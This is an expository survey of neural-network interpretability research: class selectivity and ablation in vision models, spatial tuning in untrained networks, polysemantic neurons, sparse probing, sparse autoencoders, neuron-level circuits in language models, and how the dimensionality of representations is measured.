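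Recognising a class usually depends on several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. Because this procedure selects units by the damage their removal causes, it shows how concentrated the network's reliance is but not whether a unit's selectivity predicts that damage. The concentration also depends on training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the class-specific damage from removing any one unit in the layer where Zhou and colleagues applied it.

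Ablation has since given similar class-specific results outside vision. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing class-specific neurons from an audio model made it worse at recognizing angry and happy speech but barely affected its recognition of other emotions. In a test on musical genres, though, removing such neurons improved recognition of country and pop.

The size of a unit's weights was a better guide to its overall importance than its selectivity. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights was related to both the overall loss of accuracy from removing it and the loss in the worst-affected class. This pattern holds only partly for individual weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked every weight by its size and by how much accuracy changed without it.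 The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with 10% for unrelated rankings. Removing the largest tenth of the weights and retraining the network left accuracy 10–20% below its original level, but the lasting loss came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

### Training networks without selective units

Because an ablation removes a unit that was there throughout training, it doesn't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that several units may carry the same information, so removing any one of them does little harm even if the information is essential.

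They therefore changed selectivity during training. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures its classification errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity.

A negative α makes selective units increase the loss, so training discourages them, while a positive α has the opposite effect. The term applied to every layer except the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

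| Network and data set | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | divided by about 20 | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 5 | down 0.5 points |
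| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | divided by 10 | down about 1 point |

Encouraging selectivity, by contrast, significantly lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, even at the smallest positive α. At α = 5, accuracy was only about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the extra selectivity came from units that were silent for most images, but at a setting where accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active for at least 80% of images.

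Penalising selectivity in single units might only move it into combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos first used canonical correlation analysis, which measures the similarity of two networks regardless of how their axes are rotated. If the penalty only rotated selectivity away from single units, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised one, but it resembled the ordinary one less at every penalty strength except the weakest. They then searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

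In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum class selectivity of directions stayed about the same regardless of the penalty's strength, even though the penalty applied to units in those layers too. Directions close to the output could therefore be as selective for classes as in an ordinary network even when training had discouraged selectivity in single units, and measuring only the units would miss this.

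The CIFAR-10 result shows even more clearly why a unit's selectivity shouldn't be equated with what the layer represents. With selectivity cut by a factor of 20, a typical unit has almost the same average activity for every class, yet the network classifies nearly as well as before. All the information it uses must still pass through those units. Some of that information may be visible in single units, though, because the selectivity index averages each channel over the whole image. A channel could have the same average for cats and dogs but be active in different places.

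These experiments show that good classification doesn't require high class selectivity in single units. They are weaker evidence that the selectivity a network normally learns is harmful, because the penalty also changes other aspects of training and improved accuracy in only one of the three networks. The effect of selectivity also depends on how performance is measured. In later work by Leavitt and Morcos, encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image), while discouraging it made them more robust to naturalistic distortions.

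Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They followed a ResNet-50 through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

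A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and intermediate layers made the network significantly less accurate when it was applied from the start of training. When the penalty began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. When the penalty lasted only for the first few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over 20 or more epochs. A mild penalty made little difference even from the start, so the early rise in selectivity seems to matter only in that suppressing it strongly does lasting harm. Encouraging extra selectivity in the first few epochs did not help.

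Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units provide a crude shortcut early in training, when the activity of early and late layers is very similar and late layers could reuse class information from the early ones. They describe the selective units that remain in trained networks as a vestige of this phase. Their ablations partly support this account. In most of the early and intermediate layers, removing the most selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, but removing random units did more damage at every epoch. Selective units were more important than random ones throughout training only in the last group of layers. Whether selective units matter therefore depends on the layer's position, which a single correlation for the whole network cannot show.

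### Transformers and larger models

Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. What counts as a unit is less obvious in these models. *IRIS* (2026) tests selectivity for orientation using three sets of axes, including the coordinates of the residual stream and the neurons of the MLPs. The residual stream, which has no privileged basis, serves as a baseline.

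Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied MLP neurons in image models with up to 5 billion parameters. They ran the same images through two independently trained models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Untrained control models had few matches and no consistent trend with size.

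Their explanation is that a network gives its most important features their own neurons and stores the others in superposition. If so, selective neurons in large models should represent features that reduce the loss substantially. The apparent conflict with the early ablation results may arise because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, and a neuron can respond to one useful feature that many classes share. For example, one of the units that Zhou and colleagues ablated responded to wheels, and removing it harmed performance on several classes of which wheels are a part. Matching neurons between models also does not test the effect of removing them.

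### Spatial units in networks that never learned to navigate

Neuroscientists have found place cells in and around the hippocampus that are active at particular locations, head-direction cells that are active when the animal faces a particular way, and border cells that are active near walls. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) used artificial networks that had never learned to navigate to test whether such activity is good evidence that the brain uses these cells for navigation.

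Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory room containing a small square area. A simulated animal could stand at any of 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid and look in 24 directions, 15 degrees apart, which gives 6,936 views. They fed these views to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and to a vision transformer. They used two versions of each network, one trained to recognise objects and one with random weights.

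They then fitted linear decoders to each layer's activity at a sample of the locations and tested them on the rest. When fitted on 30% of the locations, the decoders estimated the animal's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall far more accurately than guessing at random or always giving a central value. This was true even of the untrained networks, although the untrained VGG-16 did worse than the trained one. A likely reason is that neighbouring positions give similar views, so even a unit with random weights will usually change its activity gradually as the animal moves. A weighted sum of thousands of such units can then approximate a coordinate.

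Many units also passed tests for spatial cells. To find place cells, for example, Luo and colleagues looked for units with a patch of activity that covered at least 10 pixels and at most half of the map. Most units responded to a mixture of variables, often location and heading together. The number of units of each type in a layer had no clear relation to how well the decoders worked there.

To test whether the spatial units mattered, Luo and colleagues ranked all the units by the strength of their spatial tuning, removed the highest-ranked ones and refitted the decoders on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, even after they removed a large proportion of the units, and removing equally many random units gave similar results. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights reduced accuracy considerably more, though decoding was still possible. In these networks, a unit's spatial tuning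 was a poor guide to how much the decoder relied on it.

Refitting the decoder after removing units tests whether the remaining units still contain the information, but not whether the network uses the removed ones. If most units have some spatial tuning, as they did here, the decoder can still combine information from many units after the best ones are removed.

A decoder that isn't refitted can fail for a different reason, as in a more recent experiment on VGG-16. In *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026) added layers that rate how pleasant an image is, then trained the model on striped patches shown beside pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Single units and the population showed the same change. In the last hidden layer, the units' responses to the patches became more correlated with their responses to the photographs, and a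 decoder trained on the photographs sorted the patches correctly about 75% of the time.

A decoder for the stripes' orientation, fitted before this training, fell from 100% accuracy to chance. The last hidden layer must still distinguish the two orientations, in a form the old decoder could not detect, because the model computed its ratings from that layer and now rated one orientation 2.3 and the other 8.0 on a nine-point scale. Leem and colleagues instead concluded that an emotional code had overwritten the orientation.

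### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published three reviews alongside *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*. Its editors called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The most critical reviewer argued that Luo and colleagues had used weaker criteria than studies of real brains. For place cells, those studies commonly measure how much information a cell's activity gives about location, a stricter test than counting patches of activity. Place-like units whose activity did not depend on heading would have been the most convincing, but they were a small minority, and the examples in the paper had much weaker tuning than real place cells.

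The same reviewer thought that many units were responding to visual features. The activity of the network's head-direction units varied a good deal with location, whereas the activity of most real head-direction cells barely does. Real head-direction cells also shift together when an experimenter moves a landmark, including the cells for directions facing away from it, which would not happen if each cell reacted separately to the view. The network's border units appeared to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, while real border cells keep responding when the wall's appearance changes.

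Another reviewer suspected that distinctive patterns on the walls of this particular room revealed the animal's position. The reviewer also noted that real spatial cells keep their tuning in the dark, which a purely visual account cannot explain, and that rodents probably have poorer vision than these networks.

Decoding position is also a different task from navigating. The critical reviewer found it unsurprising that a linear decoder could recover position from weakly tuned units, given how many there were. To show that spatial units have no special role in spatial cognition, Luo and colleagues would need to remove them from a network that navigates and test how well it navigates without them. The reviewer also said the paper ignored experiments that directly manipulate spatial cells in brains, which are part of the evidence for those cells' role.

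The reviewer's most general objection was to how Luo and colleagues used a control. They had shown that a network without any spatial training can produce spatial tuning. To draw a conclusion about the brain, they also needed to show that the tuning of real cells is no stronger or more reliable than the network's, and they had not compared the two. The reviewer added that "place cell" describes when a cell is active, not what it is for.

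The remaining reviewer was more sympathetic and found the method consistent, but asked why the study left out grid cells, the best-known spatial cells. The reviewer also wondered whether most neuroscientists already consider sorting cells into types an old approach. Finally, the reviewer objected that fitting decoders to spatial targets had in effect turned an object-recognition network into a navigation system.

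In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said that the reviewers had misunderstood their purpose. They were offering a null model, and argued that researchers should test claims about special cell types against such models. It was not meant as a model of the brain, so it did not have to reproduce every finding about spatial cells. They defended linear decoders as standard practice in neuroscience, and noted that the networks' own weights stayed fixed and that decoding also worked in untrained networks. They planned new experiments with different rooms and with images blurred to imitate rodent vision.

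The reply deals well with the complaint that the networks are unlike brains, since a null model doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. But it doesn't answer the demand for a quantitative comparison, and without one the word "superfluousness" in the title is stronger than the experiments can support. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* also defends the idea that place cells need little specialised learning, arguing that learned connections dedicated to place cannot easily explain much of what place cells do.

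The untrained networks support the conclusion that spatial tuning in a trained artificial network is not by itself evidence of learning, as with mixed selectivity in random reservoir networks. This conclusion doesn't depend on how real place cells behave. The same caution applies to the population analysis, because linear decoders could also read position from the untrained networks.

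## Do single neurons in language models miss what groups of neurons show?

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which is the main reason researchers stopped treating single neurons as the basic unit of analysis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an early layer of a small model that responds to the second word of "prime factors" and to a wide variety of other phrases. Reading the texts that activate it most would not reveal this variety, because 16 of the top 20 examples in a search of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) came from German words that start with "Schönhe".

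A neuron that responds to more than one feature is polysemantic. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features in two neurons, along directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore a reason to look at directions, but they don't prove that a layer uses superposition.

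### How many neurons does a probe need?

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing, a method that trains linear probes limited to k neurons from a layer, and varied k. They tested more than 100 features of text, such as its language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation. They probed MLP neurons, recorded after the nonlinear function, in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

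They scored each probe by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and recall R is the share of positive examples it finds. If a fifth of the examples are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" scores 0.33. The table gives averages over models and features, using the best layer in each case.

| Neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
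|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Random neurons | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

On average, the best neuron did nearly as well as the best eight. Random neurons did much worse. Even so, they may have done better than neurons drawn from the whole layer, because every method started with the layer's 1,024 neurons whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples.

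That first step also limits what we can conclude from the small gain that extra neurons give. It discards neurons that show no difference on their own, and the later probes read only weighted sums, so both steps would miss a feature stored as the parity of two neurons. The scores show that pooling more neurons adds little for a typical feature, but they don't measure how much information the interactions between neurons carry.

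The clearest single-neuron features were broad contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. The Go neuron responded to the word "return", which many programming languages use, only when the surrounding code was Go. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model increased the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected the loss on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating one neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%.

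It is hard to show that even these neurons have a single meaning, because a rare second meaning may never appear in the sample. The result also depends on the choice of negative examples. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when the negative examples were random words. But over a larger body of text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and section titles accounted for the rest.

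Two-word phrases such as "social security" gave a different result. Many single neurons distinguished such a phrase from others that shared one of its words, but they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding the activity of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of words in the data. The three neurons respond to mostly different unrelated phrases, so "social security", which activates all of them, produces the largest total.

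For some features, no small group of neurons was enough. Probes that tested whether a factual statement was false became more accurate as they used more neurons, up to 90% accuracy with about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even the most accurate probe detected an unexpected ending to the sentence rather than falsehood.

A probe can also fail with one neuron and succeed with three when there is no superposition. The models had separate neurons for whether a person is alive, for gender and for particular sports. A probe for living female footballers would need all three neurons, but each has a clear meaning, so a researcher studying them one at a time would miss very little.

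### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes find only the features that a researcher has thought to label. To find others, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which rewrites a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, write the standard version as two equations:

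a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first equation turns the activation vector x into a, a longer list of numbers called latents. The second uses the latents to build x̂, a reconstruction of x. The W terms are weight matrices and the b terms are constant offsets, all learned in training. The training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, which is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. A Top-K SAE instead keeps only the k largest latents and needs no penalty.

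The earlier example of three colours in two units shows both steps. Suppose the three rows of W_enc are the directions for red, green and blue, the columns of W_dec are the same directions, and all the offsets are zero. For red alone, x is (1, 0), the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. For red and green together, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the SAE identifies both colours. But the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), which is half of x, and the other half is the SAE's error term.

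With an SAE, researchers study learned directions instead of single neurons. Each latent has a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly it responds to each unit, and a column of W_dec, which is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Both can involve every unit in the layer. Researchers can label or ablate a latent much like a neuron, but it belongs to a second, separately trained network. They cannot always determine from the usual summary scores whether an SAE has found anything the original network learned.

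### Circuits built from neurons and from latents

Researchers came to rely on SAEs to trace how a language model computes an answer because they assumed that an explanation in terms of neurons would involve too many of them to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

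Arora and colleagues' main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences have another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score m is the logit (the model's raw score for a word) of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one. For each of four sentence types, they chose components using 300 pairs of sentences and tested those components on 40 other pairs.

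A circuit here is a set of components, such as neurons or latents, that is meant to account for the model's behaviour on the task. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two components. Let m(all) be the average score of the intact model and m(none) the score when every candidate component is held at its mean. Let m(C) be the score when only the circuit's components work normally, and m(rest) the score when everything except the circuit does. Then

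faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

Suppose the intact model scores 6, the fully ablated model scores 1, the circuit alone scores 5.5, and the model without the circuit scores 1.5. Faithfulness is then (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. A circuit that leaves out backup components could still score well on faithfulness, but its completeness score would be too high because the backups would still do the task after the circuit was removed.

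The result depended heavily on which MLP activity the researchers measured. A transformer's MLP computes its neurons' activity, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the coordinates of this output as "neurons". Arora and colleagues also tried the activity before the multiplication, and found that circuits about 100 times smaller achieved similar faithfulness and completeness.

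Measuring circuits in output coordinates could make neurons look worse because each neuron writes to many coordinates. Suppose a single neuron performs a task by adding (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to the residual stream when it is active. The circuit has one component when counted in neurons but four when counted in output coordinates, and dropping any of the four loses part of the effect. A real neuron in this model writes to 4,096 coordinates. The output coordinates also lack the privileged status that neurons have as a basis, so the earlier comparisons had set the SAEs' learned directions against largely arbitrary axes.

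The rest of the gap came from how the researchers chose components. They could not test every possible circuit, so they estimated each component's effect and took the highest-scoring ones. The standard estimate, integrated gradients, averages the slope of m at several points between the component's activity for one sentence and its activity for the paired sentence. With this method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

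Arora and colleagues then used RelP, a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while calculating the slope and needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. With RelP, circuits of about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were almost perfectly faithful and complete, so neurons did as well as SAE latents. They used RelP only to choose the neurons, and ran the ablations that tested them on the original model.

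The pattern also held in two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, where enlarging the SAE's dictionary from about 16,000 latents to 65,000 made no significant difference, and when the researchers chose neurons without using paired sentences. The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism, because the neuron circuits leave out the attention heads that carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Two hundred is also just the smallest number that this search needed, and a better search could lower the number for neurons, latents or both.

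Arora and colleagues ran a second test on a version of the model trained to follow instructions, asking it questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced 257 neurons for this question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states.

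A single neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. One neuron can therefore have a large and specific effect in a model of this size. However, the six groups were selected by hand, so they are weaker evidence than the agreement circuits.

### Groups of neurons that recur across millions of texts

In both of these tests, a researcher first chose a task. In November 2026, Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons without deciding in advance what the groups should do (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). They ran the model on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they estimated how much every MLP neuron affected the prediction of the next token by multiplying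 the neuron's activity by the slope of the predicted token's log probability with respect to that activity. They then kept the top five neurons in each layer.

They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together among these top neurons much more often than expected from their separate frequencies. The Leiden method, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks, divided the linked neurons into communities of up to 128.

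To test the communities on another 10 million prompts, Shilov and colleagues measured how far an ablation moved the model's predicted probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. A community passed on a prompt if three conditions held in the same set of layers:

- Removing the community changed the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also changed it a lot.
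- Keeping the community while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers changed it little (at most 0.2).

In the last two tests, the researchers left in place a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important for over a fifth of all prompts.

At least one community passed the test on 10.3% of the prompts. The share fell to 8.7% when a community had to pass over at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it had to pass over twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for about 6.7% of prompts. A passing community accounts for what the MLP neurons in certain layers contribute, while the rest of the model still runs as usual.

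Some communities will pass by luck because thousands are tried on each prompt. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, preserving the communities' sizes and how often each neuron appeared. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones covered 2.9%. This suggests that the grouping matters, though shuffled communities still reached nearly a third of the raw coverage.

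Most of the communities have fairly modest functions. A language model sorted them by function, though its labels may be inaccurate. It put 42% under common phrases such as "make up" and another 20% under lowering the probability of a particular word. Under 4% involved retrieving facts or computing. The method finds frequent behaviours more easily and examined only the last position in each prompt, so the remaining 90% of prompts may involve small groups of neurons that it missed.

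### Does a group of six neurons count as a population?

One of the communities helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the community it is "crucial". The main version has six neurons, one in each of six layers. The researchers tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they selected without checking whether the community passed its tests. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, while keeping the six and four "always on" neurons, gave only 0.053.

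Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with the other neurons in those layers still removed. The table gives some of the results, with letters standing for the neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14.

| Members of the community kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except A (layer 14) and B (layer 5) | 0.65 |
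| All except A, B and C (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| Only A | 0.68 |
| Only A and B | 0.07 |
| Only B and C | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. This single-unit test misses neuron A's importance, but a different one, which keeps only one neuron at a time, would have identified A immediately. Neither test would show that B and C together can largely replace A. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

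Whether this is a "single-unit" or a "population" finding depends on whether we are asking if neurons are good axes for describing the computation or if studying one neuron at a time is enough. For "an", neurons are good axes, since six of them nearly reproduce the prediction, but studying one at a time is not enough. The agreement circuits of about 200 neurons also support using neurons as axes, though 200 neurons are hardly a single-unit explanation. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

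The 2026 results undermine one argument for SAEs, that only learned directions can give small circuits, but they don't support the older hope that each neuron has one meaning. Arora and colleagues looked up what activates the neurons in one of their agreement circuits, and several had mixed meanings. One neuron's activity is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another's is positive at the end of phrases that join two names, such as "Chen and Sandino", and negative for plural forms in languages other than English. Most of these other meanings never come up in a test made of short English sentences about parents and secretaries, so a polysemantic neuron can look as if it had only one meaning.

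SAEs also leave part of a layer's activity unexplained. When an SAE's reconstruction replaces that activity, the unexplained part is lost unless the researcher adds it back as an error term. In the comparison on subject-verb agreement, an SAE circuit could include this error term as a component if its estimated effect was large enough. An SAE circuit can therefore match the neurons' faithfulness partly through a component that has no label and no single direction. A circuit of neurons needs no error term, because the neurons are the model's own activity.

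Zhang and colleagues point out that SAE latents can also be polysemantic. They treat a concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A latent that responds to tigers and cars is polysemantic for people who have separate words for the two, so the term is in this sense relative to human vocabulary. Requiring several latents to be active together can pick out a narrower set of inputs, so the choice between analyzing one unit and analyzing several also applies to SAE latents.

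Two latents can together identify a concept that neither identifies alone, as with the two on/off units whose classes differ by parity. Suppose one latent is active when u₁ − u₂ is above −1 and another when u₂ − u₁ is above −1. Each is active for both inputs in which the units match and for one in which they differ, so the two are active together only when the units match. Zhang and colleagues prove that a set of ReLU latents can isolate a concept in this way only if no input outside the concept is a weighted average of the concept's examples. If the examples form a ring around another input, no such set exists, however large the dictionary.

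## How many dimensions does the activity occupy, and what does the number mean?

How many dimensions a layer's activity fills depends on how its units vary together. The joint activity of two units spreads over a plane if they vary independently, but lies on a line if they always take the same value.

"Dimension" has more than one meaning. The embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, possibly curved, where the activity lies. The two can differ widely for the same layer.

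### Principal components and the participation ratio

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. To find these directions, the researcher subtracts each unit's mean and computes the covariance matrix, whose entries measure how much each pair of units varies together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions, called principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

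The three-unit layer that responds to cats and dogs in dim and bright light has a covariance matrix with rows (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 0. The first component is the direction (1, 1, 1), which tracks brightness, and the second is (1, −1, 0), which separates cats from dogs. The zero eigenvalue means the activity lies in a plane. PCA found both directions without any labels, but only because they happen to be at right angles and have different variances.

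In a real layer, almost every direction has some variance, so counting the non-zero eigenvalues tells a researcher little. One alternative is to count how many components it takes to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. Another is the participation ratio, where λ stands for the eigenvalues:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The activity extends in three directions, and it takes all three to reach 95% of the variance, but the ratio is only 2 because one direction holds two-thirds of the variance. If the three directions had equal variance, the ratio would be 3. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), a study of transformers, accordingly interprets the ratio as a number of equally active dimensions. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025)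 give the rule of thumb that when the ratio is 20, the 20 largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. Counting such coordinates takes a different kind of method. A popular one is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) sets out the calculation:

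1. For each activation vector, find the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each one find P(μ), the share of ratios that are no larger.
4. Plot −ln(1 − P(μ)) against ln μ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

The method works because the volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^d. If points are spread evenly around a given point, its nearest neighbour, at distance r₁, is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball that reaches the second nearest, at distance r₂. The probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than μ is therefore μ^(−d), and plotting the negative logarithm of this probability against log μ gives a straight line with slope d. The median ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions, so estimates of high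 dimensions depend on small differences between distances.

TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so the points need to be evenly spread only within a very small region, where a curved surface is also nearly flat. Facco and colleagues tested it on data with uneven density and curvature in up to 20 dimensions.

Noise is a bigger problem, because if it scatters points on a curve in every direction by more than the spacing between neighbours, TwoNN includes the dimensions of the noise in its estimate. In a simulation with added noise, Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the true value. They got close to the true value by computing a corrected participation ratio within a small ball around each point and shrinking the ball. In an artificial network, variables the researcher isn't interested in, such as the topic of a sentence, can inflate the estimate in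 the same way.

### Why a curve can fill six dimensions

*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) explains the difference between the two kinds of dimension with a printed sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The paper is still a two-dimensional surface, but the crane takes up three dimensions. PCA would show the crane's shape, but reading the text requires a nonlinear method that unfolds the sheet.

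Perich's example from the brain is the activity of grid cells in rats moving around a two-dimensional space. Researchers recorded more than a hundred cells, and PCA showed that most of the activity lay in about six dimensions. A nonlinear method then showed that the activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates specify a position. Perich considers a hundred-plus, six and two all valid answers to how many dimensions the activity has.

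Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a similar gap when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model's input doesn't include an image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare that number with the line width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

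To test this, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after the second layer over all tokens with that count. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. A point's position on the curve depends only on the character count, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, while the embedding dimension is about 6.

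Averaging determines part of this result. It produces one vector for each character count, and a researcher can always draw a line through those vectors in order. Gurnee and colleagues found that the line is smooth, so similar counts have similar vectors, and that it occupies only a few dimensions, although 150 points could span up to 149. Averaging also removes most of what the layer represents about the text, so the six dimensions describe the character count, not the whole layer.

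A linear probe predicted the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A linear probe can succeed even if the model stores the count along a curve, just as height alone tells you how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase, so this result doesn't show that the count is stored along a single direction.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model might need the extra dimensions partly to tell neighbouring counts apart. If the vectors for 150 counts lay on a straight line, they would have to either differ greatly in length or sit very close together. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the vectors at similar lengths and still separate neighbouring counts.

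The model also needs more than one dimension to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by applying a matrix to each and taking their dot product. If both quantities were single numbers, this would in effect multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the count increased, with no peak where the line is nearly full. With more dimensions, the head can rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product then peaks just before the end of the line.

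Several heads do this with different offsets. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two components account for 92% of the sum's variance. The number of characters remaining has a smaller range than the character count, which may be why it needs fewer dimensions.

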